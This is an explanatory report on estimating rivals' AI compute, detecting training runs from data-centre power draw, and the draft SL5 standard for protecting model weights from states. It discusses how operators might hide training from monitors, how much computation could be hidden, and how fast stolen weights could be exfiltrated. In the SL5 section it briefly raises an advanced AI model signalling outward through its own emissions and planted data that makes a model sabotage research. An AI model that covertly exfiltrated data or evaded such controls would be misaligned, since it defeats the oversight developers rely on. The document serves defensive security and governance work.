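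Anthropic's disclosure is compatible with the satellite estimates. It concerns how much computation individual models used, while Epoch AI's directory estimates how many chips exist, and both can be right if a developer has far more capacity than it puts into any one model. But the disclosure does imply that large training runs are harder to spot. A company that can build a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could do so on 25,000 H100s in about four months, and many data centres have that many chips.

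### Clues from products, staff and leaks

Outsiders also use prices, test scores and rumours to guess what a developer has. Most of these are weaker evidence than satellite images, but some provide evidence about things that satellite images can't show.

A larger model usually costs more to run and answers more slowly, because the chips must read more weights for each token. In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used prices and speeds to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. Press reports had put the older GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion, so Erdil concluded that leading models had become much smaller even as they improved. The developers have not published the actual figures.

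Prices also depend on competition, profit margins and how many chips a developer can spare. Anthropic charged five times as much for Claude Mythos Preview as for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos may have cost five times as much to run, or Anthropic may have charged more because nobody else sold anything as capable. Nesov's overestimate shows how much a wrong assumption about costs can distort an estimate of training compute.

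Benchmark scores are the best public evidence of how good a released model is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Scores can therefore show that something important has changed, but not whether the cause was better methods or more computation.

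Test results are less informative about the strongest models, whose abilities can exceed what the tests measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours. METR could not measure much beyond that without new tasks.

Forecasts based on such scores depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, considered what would happen if this task length doubled every month. Starting from 87 hours, seven doublings would bring it to more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. If each doubling took two months, the same calculation would give fewer than 1,000 hours. The analysis warned that the pace might not last.

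Developers sometimes test a model in public under another name. In April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its answers were good enough that many users suspected OpenAI had made it. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and OpenAI researcher William Fedus confirmed that the company had been testing a version of it on the site. The test gave attentive competitors some early evidence of the model's quality, but OpenAI was about to release the model anyway.

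A company's hiring can suggest what it is working on or where it thinks it is weak. In its failed lawsuit, xAI argued that OpenAI had recruited an xAI engineer because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning. That is possible, but a company that was ahead would also want good engineers, so hiring is better evidence of a developer's priorities than of its progress.

**Accidental leaks.** Business partners often know about a model before the public does. In August 2025, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, published a description of GPT-5 and its four versions too early, then removed it. The information was accurate, but OpenAI launched the model within about a day, so competitors could hardly have used it. A leak during a training run would be much more useful to them.

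Press reports can be the most informative public evidence, because a journalist's source may know what actually happened. In July 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 can perform up to about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying these figures gives around 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The firm also reported that GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 13 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the same total.

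The match shows that the reported figures are consistent with one another. It is weaker evidence that they are true, because one firm supplied all of them and OpenAI has not confirmed them. Still, the report gave utilisation and training time, the two numbers that satellites can't provide.

### Why unreleased models are hard to see

An unreleased model has no price, public response speed or independent test scores, and it won't appear on a public testing site if its developer keeps it entirely in-house. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, press reports, hiring and evidence of computing capacity, though the developer could be using that capacity for something else.

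The disclosure of 4 December showed how much outsiders can miss when they rely on public evidence. According to 机器之心, Anthropic revealed three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, and their scores on its own index of general capability.

| Claude model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|
| Internal model, August | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2, the strongest released model | 179.4 |
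| Internal model, September | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 186.3 |

For at least two months, Anthropic had therefore had a model better than any it sold, and by November the gap had grown to 6.9 points. For comparison, its public models had gained 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An outsider who accurately tested every released Claude model would still have underestimated the company's best model.

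That gap matters most if a developer uses its best model to speed up its own research. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is accelerating AI development, and that measuring it takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly notes that if companies don't release their most powerful systems quickly, the public evidence needed to judge a forecast may arrive late.

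For now, outsiders depend mainly on what developers choose to reveal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing capacity, how much of their research is done by AI and how well people oversee it. Such figures would help show whether a developer is using its capacity for training, which satellite images cannot establish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published loss curves that include unreleased models. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

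## Detecting a training run from its power draw

A satellite image can show that a data centre is running, but not what its chips are doing. Second-to-second changes in its power draw are more informative. Training a large model makes thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, and several experiments in 2026 suggest that a meter can detect this. The researchers had in mind treaty inspectors checking compliance with an agreement to limit AI training. Inspectors could install their own equipment, so they would be much better placed to take these measurements than a competitor on another continent.

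### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, each chip works on its own share of the data, then exchanges results with other chips before starting the next step. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. No chip can move on until the slowest has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. Ko and Zhu (2025) built a widely used model of this pattern in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In their model, each cycle lasts about a second, and the chips spend 55% to 80% of it calculating.

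Suppose 10,000 chips each swing by 300 watts. If they swing together, the building's power draw moves by 3 megawatts. If they fluctuated independently, most of the swings would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by only about 30 kilowatts (300 watts × √10,000), because the total fluctuation would grow with the square root of the number of chips.

Serving customers makes power draw fluctuate too, but without the steady rhythm of training. Requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length, and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch as others finish. Ordinary cloud computing has an even smoother power draw. Its data centres run millions of small jobs, so their total power changes over minutes or hours, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power swings from training.

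The power draw of real training jobs doesn't always cycle once a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the Virginia utility Dominion Energy recorded data-centre load cycling about every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for a grid stability problem. Three small training jobs analysed in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) had cycles of 10 to 16 seconds.

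### Readings from a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen.

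Because this experiment used a single chip, it did not detect the rhythm in power draw that chips produce together when they exchange results. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights. The result shows that training can be distinguished up close, but it does not show that anyone could do so from outside the building. The models tested were also small, with at most 21 billion parameters, compared with 379 billion for the K2 Team's largest.

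In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the chip's own counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without attaching a probe. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Against the hardest disguised workloads, which were unlike anything in its training data, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%, and at the low end the software missed more than half of the training.

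Another weakness of the chip's counters is that the operator's own software reports them, so a dishonest operator could send false readings unless the hardware prevented it. This matters less to a cloud company checking on its tenants, because the company controls the hardware.

Both methods learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. The study used 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200 and a tiny model with 168 million parameters. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

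One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. The method also needs a recording that includes all of the permitted work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor sounded an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would notice. When the recording included some training, the monitor could miss later training with no sign of a problem.

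### Readings from the whole building

An inspector might find it easier to install one power meter for a building than a probe for every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this approach with simulated power readings because they had no recordings from a large facility. In each five-minute simulation, a data centre used 90% of its AI power either for one large training run or for serving customers, with smaller training jobs in the background in both cases.

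The detector looks for a repeating pattern in power draw that persists, though its timing may drift because a real run slows down when a chip overheats or a network link is congested. It found at least 96% of the training runs that operators did not try to hide. The researchers set its sensitivity so that 1% of five-minute recordings without a large run would cause a false alarm. A day contains 288 such periods, so a site that only served customers would cause about three false alarms a day. An inspector could avoid most of these by waiting to see whether the pattern continued, because a frontier run lasts for weeks or months.

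The 96% figure depends on how realistic the simulation is. Ko and Zhu based the training part on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the serving part themselves and did not check it against real data centres. They also searched only for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. That range includes Dominion's 2.5-second cycle but not the cycles of Parshall's small jobs. A detector could search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of data.

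Other workloads can also draw power in a rhythm like that of training. The researchers built more elaborate classifiers and tested them on five imitations, including a repetitive non-AI program and customer requests sent at regular intervals. The classifiers labelled all five as training in at least 97% of recordings. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate a site, but it doesn't prove that anyone is training a model there.

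All four studies also tested methods of concealment. In a small-scale test, the method that worked best in the simulated data centre needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

### Who could take the readings

| Who | What they could measure | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspector | Power at the building or the chips, with a trusted meter | Needs an agreement that grants access |
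| Data-centre landlord or cloud company | The building's power and sometimes the chips' own counters | Contracts with tenants |
| Electricity utility | Power at the site's grid connection | Ordinary billing records are too coarse |
| Intruder | Whatever the meter or system they break into records | Has to get in without being caught |

The detector does not need a sophisticated meter. In the simulations, it worked well if the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

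A cloud company may already have the equipment to detect a customer's training run. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that cloud companies could keep records for regulators, because they can monitor the chips they rent out. The same access could tell a cloud company when a customer was training, which is awkward if the company also develops its own models. However, even without monitoring, it would know how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

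Parshall explains that a commercial electricity meter samples power thousands of times a second but typically stores only a 15-minute average. If a training run's power draw rises and falls once a second, each average covers about 900 cycles, so the pattern doesn't appear in the utility's records.

Some utilities also have faster instruments, commonly taking 30 or 60 readings a second, which they use to keep the grid stable. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Jones and Vanfretti (2026) used Dominion's readings from an AI training load to show that its rhythm changed over two months, so at least one utility already has this kind of record. Others may soon follow, since Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the grid operator Southwest Power Pool plans to require higher-resolution recorders. A utility can't always tell why the load changed, though, because a drop in computing and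 a switch to backup power can look the same from the grid.

The signal also fades with distance. Parshall added the power traces of small training jobs, scaled to 16 chips, to real recordings from the California Institute of Technology's campus grid. The beat was often clear at a single building's meter but could disappear among other loads further up the grid. A frontier data centre with its own grid connection should be much easier to monitor, because it is far larger and fewer other customers share the line.

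A government can probably obtain such records in its own country. Parshall notes that American law protects businesses less than households from this kind of search, and that Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with unusually high electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that monitoring power records requires the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government would rarely get.

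An intruder might instead break into the systems that store the readings. Someone who could reach the chips' supply cables could often steal something more valuable than the timing of a run. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier experiments that recovered neural-network architectures and weights from physical emissions. Those results are one reason to shield the most sensitive machines.

### What a detected run leaves unknown

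Power readings could show how long a run lasts, which satellite images can't. Someone who saw the regular power swings of training start and stop could tell a 30-day run from a 90-day one, although several shorter runs in a row could look like one long run.

The size of the power swing is a poor guide to how many chips a run uses. Power falls by about 30% between computing phases in Ko and Zhu's model, but *EasyRider* reports that large clusters can shed 80% to 95% of their load. A swing of 30 megawatts could therefore come from a run that uses 100 megawatts or from one that uses about 35. A grid operator might still be able to tell which sites were working together, because power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm at every campus sharing a job, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026).

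Total energy use doesn't settle the question either, because it depends on more than the amount of computation:

*energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead*

A meter reading alone can't show how many operations a chip performed, because it gives only the total energy used, and the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. A chip that uses 700 joules on arithmetic could have done 700 trillion operations at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 350 trillion at two.

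Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate an upper limit on the computation an operator could hide from someone monitoring power draw. In the worst case, the limit was 1.16 times what the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format. It can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. They also found that an operator could hide at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. With all the additional checks they considered, such as rerunning the declared work, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

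Those figures assume the operator is trying to cheat. An outsider measuring an honest developer's run could make a better estimate, but would still have to guess the number format and utilisation.

Power readings from a building reveal little about the developer's methods. How quickly the power draw rises and falls depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step, the hardware and how the chips divide the work. Many combinations of these could produce the same pattern, and even an outsider who identified the right one would not learn how the developer chose its data or designed its reinforcement learning.

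Power draw reveals little about whether a training run is succeeding. In a simulated data centre, a program that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update had the same power pattern as a real run, even though its model never improved. Interruptions are also ambiguous. Repeated ones may indicate trouble, as when the K2 Team had to restart from one checkpoint more than forty times, but hardware failures also interrupt healthy runs, and a developer may stop a run because it has finished.

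### Why a distant rival would learn less

Unlike an inspector, a rival abroad cannot choose where to put the meter, record the site's normal work beforehand or visit after an alarm. The high detection rates also come from tests where the researchers knew which activities they were trying to tell apart, while a rival looking at a grid connection may not even know who is renting the chips.

Operators are also smoothing their power draw because large swings can strain the grid, and this makes training harder to detect from outside. The American utility Southern Company limits how much a facility's power may vary at the frequencies typical of training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes smoothing software that removed the training pulses completely. Batteries can also flatten the load. An inspector could still detect the swings by placing the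 meter between the battery and the chips, but someone relying on the utility's readings could not.

A competitor would often learn little from even a perfect detector, because it can usually assume that a leading developer is training something and would rather know how good the next model will be. Detection is more useful to an inspector enforcing a ban, who wants to know whether any large training is taking place, which is close to what these experiments measure.

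Power readings would be more useful for a site whose purpose is unclear, such as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. A fast meter there could probably help show whether the chips were training models or serving customers, but a foreign competitor would need access to the meter's readings.

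## What it takes to protect model weights from a state

Ordinary commercial security can keep out amateurs and many criminals. A developer that wants to protect its weights from a determined state also has to change its buildings, its chips and the way its researchers work.

### How protection grows from SL1 to SL5

RAND describes a benchmark system for each of its five security levels, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table shows a small selection of these measures.

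| Level | Where the developer keeps the weights | How staff reach them | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly with ordinary cloud providers, in encrypted form | Relevant groups have access, and the system logs it | No set number |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | With a physical security key, and the developer blocks or regularly searches for copies that break its rules | No set number |
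| SL3 | In a few central places, on machines with no other use | Only through interfaces that make copying difficult | Two |
| SL4 | On physically separate systems, with hardware limits on outgoing data | Through special-purpose hardware with very few functions | Four |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, or in sealed devices that cannot output them | Never alone | Eight |

A developer can reach SL1 mainly by buying good security products and using them properly. RAND advises companies at this level not to build their own, because they would probably create more weaknesses than they fixed.

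SL2 requires basic security measures everywhere. A professional hacker looking for an easy target will try a forgotten server or an employee who clicks on a bad link, so the developer sends its staff fake phishing emails and pays outsiders to test its defences. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at this level, but SL2 isn't designed to stop them.

At SL3, the developer assumes that the attacker is already inside, as an employee or a hacker using an employee's computer. Staff can therefore no longer read the weight file just because they work on the model. Some can use only functions that the security team has approved. Up to 100 people can run their own code on the weights, on a server that releases very little data. Up to 50 can work freely on an isolated computer, in a room where no electronic devices can be brought in or out. Only 20 can copy the weights. These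 rules would disrupt research, because popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings need full access to the weights.

SL4 is the first level designed to defend against states, and at this level the developer stops relying on software at the most important points. A state may know of dozens of zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker hasn't discovered. Any of these might let it switch off a limit that exists only in software, but hacking can't raise the physical limit on how much data a slow cable carries. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights have to wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker can't use stolen accounts to propose and approve one overnight. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions.

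At SL5, the developer also prepares for attackers who use bribery, threats or burglary. Armed guards protect the site, inspectors check equipment about once a week for drilled holes and swapped cables, and senior staff have personal protection. The developer keeps no backup method for recovering a lost encryption key, because an attacker could use it too. If the system breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it without connecting an outside device.

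The independent layers matter because each is meant to hold even if all the others fail. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of breaking any one layer. It would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. But if four of the eight relied on the same chip and failed together, the state's chance of getting through all eight would rise to about 3%. Real layers are rarely fully independent, so counting them can make a system look safer than it is.

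### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into more specific requirements. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from frontier developers. The draft builds on a widely used catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency NIST. So far it covers only measures that take years to prepare.

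The standard is mainly for a developer whose AI can almost do AI research by itself. Such a developer might earn more by using its best model in-house than by selling access to it. That makes it more realistic to cut the model off from the internet.

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. This protects against attacks over the internet, the cheapest way for a state to make repeated attempts. The network can still link several sites. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

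Within this network, weight enclaves protect against an attacker who has already got in, perhaps through a researcher's computer. An enclave is an isolated zone that holds only the systems that need to read the weights directly, such as those that train or run the model. Everyone else sends requests to the enclave and receives answers. Each enclave must be in a single facility.

Chips in an enclave run only signed code, meaning programs that the developer has tested and marked with a digital signature. This is to stop a hacker or insider from running a program that copies the weights, but it also prevents researchers from trying out commands one at a time inside the enclave, as programmers often do. Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside it, on machines with limited privileges.

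Electronic equipment gives off signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the buildings are shielded. Shielded racks around the most sensitive machines have to cut radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Equipment that evens out the electricity supply stops outsiders from using power draw to learn about the work. Thiergart and colleagues also want to prevent an advanced AI model from varying its own emissions to send messages out. Protected areas are soundproofed and contain no wireless devices, and paired doors stop an intruder from following an employee in.

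A large model's weights are spread over many chips, which constantly exchange data. Someone with access to the machines could tap the connections, so the chips have to encrypt everything they send to one another.

Graded staff vetting is meant to stop a state from recruiting, blackmailing or planting an employee. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those in the two most sensitive of five grades are also interviewed. People in higher grades have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept post-employment restrictions. Only people in the top grade can enter protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people have to be there at all times, so a spy would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

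Supply-chain checks protect against parts altered before delivery. The developer vets its suppliers, tests a sample of its AI chips and inspects critical hardware, for example with X-rays. Outside data could also contain an attack, such as text that makes a model sabotage research, so the developer holds the data in a separate area while software screens it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no available screening method works reliably against sophisticated attackers.

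### Limiting how fast data can leave

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves an enclave. This still works if the developer never notices the attacker, because the hardware can't send data any faster. The time a theft takes is simple to calculate:

*time = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave*

Exfiltrating a 2-terabyte weight file would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, or about 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

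However, a thief might not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would take only four bits of each weight, since models stored that way still work fairly well. The 2-terabyte file uses 16 bits for each weight, so a four-bit copy would be a quarter of the size. To allow for other reductions, such as stealing only the most useful part of a model, RAND recommends treating the file as no more than a tenth of its real size.

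| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (2 terabytes) | Four-bit copy (500 gigabytes) | RAND's cautious assumption (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days | 23 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 3.3 years | 10 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the file a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

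RAND's SL5 limit is looser than its SL4 limit for a file this size, but the SL4 limit still applies to network connections. The SL5 limit also counts drives and paper documents, and several people have to approve anything that leaves. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a rate, but let each developer choose one based on the size of its model and the threats it faces.

A slow connection can still carry a lot of text. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes a second is enough for 25,000 tokens a second. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of its model as researchers, each writing 50 tokens a second. Together they produce 2 megabytes a second, and a connection that fast could carry the whole weight file out in under 12 days. But if 95% of the text is reasoning that nobody outside the enclave needs, removing it cuts the flow to 100 kilobytes a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing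 the reasoning, or sending out only research plans for weaker models to execute. The developer would then have to do any monitoring of the model's reasoning inside the enclave.

The standard relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, which isn't true of a popular public service. A million customers who each receive 50 tokens a second together need 200 megabytes a second, and the weights could leave at that rate in less than three hours. The standard would also fail if much smaller models became dangerous. A 20-gigabyte model could leave in a little over two days, even at 100 kilobytes a second.

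In those cases, Thiergart and colleagues say only that the developer needs other controls. For public services, RAND suggests a sealed device that stores the weights and runs the model but has no function for copying them out. Banks and internet security companies already protect encryption keys in a similar way, but in 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt that work. The calculations above suggest that a strict limit is practical for a very large model that only researchers use, but not for one that serves the public. Output limits also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

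### Protecting weights while a model runs

Encryption normally protects files in storage or in transit over a network. Confidential computing also protects data while a computer processes it in memory (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, *Hardware-Enabled Security*, 2026). The chip sets aside a sealed area and decrypts the weights only there. To receive the key, the chip must prove its identity and show that it is running approved software. A hacker who controls the rest of the server should then see only encrypted data.

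RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for weight security, though in 2024 they didn't consider it ready for everyday use on AI chips. It protects weights only if the decryption key stays inside the sealed area, the approved software outputs nothing except the model's answers, and the chip resists physical tampering. Encrypting the weights would achieve little if the software could also output them.

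Thiergart and colleagues found that current AI chips fall short of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and check their code, so an attacker who compromises that processor could weaken both protections. Chip makers also generally don't promise protection against physical attacks, which a state might well attempt.

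Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations in a harmful way. RAND gives the example of a function that reads a single weight. One use reveals almost nothing, but enough repetitions would copy the whole model.

One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip doesn't have to trust the main processor and checks that operations follow an approved order. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that these can't leak weights, even in combination. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it could complicate the developer's software.

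### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. It can use only records legally open to private employers, so it may miss something that an intelligence agency already knows. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois could also limit how closely it monitors employees. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new laws. But government vetting can fail too. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, two of RAND's examples of spies, both had security clearances.

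It is also unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state. A cable between cities is hard to guard along its whole length, so its security depends mostly on encryption. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row would be enough.

The draft standard therefore doesn't allow direct network links between weight enclaves, which makes it hard to train one model at several sites. Chips normally combine their results after every round of training, which can mean exchanging terabytes of data for a large model. Anything above an enclave's output limit has to travel on encrypted drives. The K2 Team's largest model needed 450,000 rounds, so training it this way would take more than 1,200 years at one delivery a day.

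Each site would instead have to work alone for long periods between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this might work for reinforcement learning, with one exchange a day, but call the idea speculative.

A developer could avoid the problem by training at a single site. That looks more practical now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less computation than outsiders had assumed. The rule would be a much greater obstacle to a run too large for any one site.

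### The case for preparing now

A developer can't put up a shielded building or redesign a chip in a few weeks. The task force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could activate it within six months of deciding to. RAND estimated in 2024 that the necessary measures might take about five years, which also points to 2029. Rivals can catch up with a new model within months, so a developer that didn't start on its defences until it had a model worth protecting would finish them far too late to protect it.

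Even the task force's schedule may be too slow. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its successor without human help. If either forecast is right, developers could need SL5 before it is ready.

Developers could reach SL5 sooner at sites that only run finished models. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is already good enough for these sites. The design uses one-way data connections and mathematical proofs that key components work as intended. Because the software is fixed and few people can enter, RAND recommends such sites mainly for national security, emergency services and trials. The design doesn't solve the harder problem of protecting training, where researchers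 need to keep changing the code.

The task force's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. NIST included the draft standard in a July 2026 workshop on AI data centre security, alongside a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). Later that month, NIST published its own draft review of threats and security gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The final version could become part of government contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, which would give developers a commercial reason to follow it.

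### What SL5 would cost

Shielded buildings and special chips would probably cost much more than security staff. At $500,000 per person, a 100-person security team would cost $50 million a year, or about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A developer could spend less on buildings and chips by protecting only its most valuable models.

Slower research may be a bigger drawback. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) warned that US government clearances take too long for AI companies, which also depend heavily on staff who aren't US citizens. She thought the strict compartmentalisation common in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

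The draft partly deals with the last problem by allowing offices in cities such as San Francisco. Researchers could stay where they live, but they would work in sealed rooms without their phones, under close monitoring. Some would probably join a less secure competitor instead. If only one developer adopted SL5, it could therefore fall behind its rivals and lose staff to them.

Most of these costs begin only when a developer activates SL5. Before then, the developer mainly has to pay for suitable buildings, develop a vetting system and persuade chip makers to add security features. Even someone who thinks working under SL5 today would be a mistake therefore has good reason to support preparing now.

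A company might prepare only the convenient parts and call the result SL5. Under the draft, a developer's own security chief or site security manager can certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list how much this self-certification is worth as an open question. Inspection by an outside body would be more convincing, particularly if governments start rewarding companies that reach a given level. Thiergart suggested cheaper electricity and exemptions from building rules as possible rewards.

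### Could it stop a top-priority operation?

Even a developer that met every requirement couldn't be sure its weights were safe from a state. A test team can imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but no company can simulate an attack on the scale that a leading state can mount. A model in use also depends on many people and suppliers, including the staff who maintain it and the factories that make its chips. The draft calls for several suppliers where possible, but acknowledges that the market may not offer them.

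These are good reasons to doubt that SL5 could protect a model indefinitely, but a developer may not need it to. If stealing the weights takes two years and rivals can build an equally good model in one, the thief gains no lead. Delay is less useful if the main danger is misuse, because an outdated model could still be dangerous.

SL5 would also make each attempt riskier. Hackers working over the internet can fail many times without leaving home, but to attack an isolated network, a state would probably have to recruit employees, enter a building or tamper with equipment, and its agents could be arrested. Since even the most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, some might choose an easier target.

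## How secure the leading developers are

Public evidence suggests OpenAI and Anthropic can keep most criminals away from their model weights, but probably not a capable state. Outsiders know much less about Google's security.

This evidence consists of promises, self-assessments, outside reviews and demonstrated breaches. In a promise, a developer states what it intends to do, and it can later change the promise. In a self-assessment, it reports what it thinks it has achieved. The developer knows its own systems best but also wants to look secure, so its admissions of weakness are more convincing than its claims of strength. Outside reviewers have less reason to flatter the company but may not see enough to judge. A demonstrated breach proves that a weakness existed, but only in the breached system.

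### Which attackers each developer promises to stop

| Developer and document | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Activists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and states using broad, untargeted techniques | Sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and states using new exploits |
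| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Depends on the model: from opportunistic professionals (SL2) to most standard state operations (SL4) | Gangs and insiders at SL2; states below SL4 |

Anthropic's list comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which set out a group of protections called ASL-3. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve those protections.

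On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers it promised to protect against. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. An employee like Linwei Ding, whose theft from Google a judge called disorganized, would presumably still be covered, but a trained spy or a skilled employee acting alone would not. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The company activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4, eight days after the change, which suggests that it was adjusting the promise to what it could deliver.

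Even Anthropic's narrower promise, to withstand corporate espionage teams, is in dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this promise covers teams at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's weights, and that the weights can be no safer than those companies. An Anthropic employee replied, agreeing that the promise covers partners' staff who can physically access the machines but are not authorized to see the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic was keeping the promise, but did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

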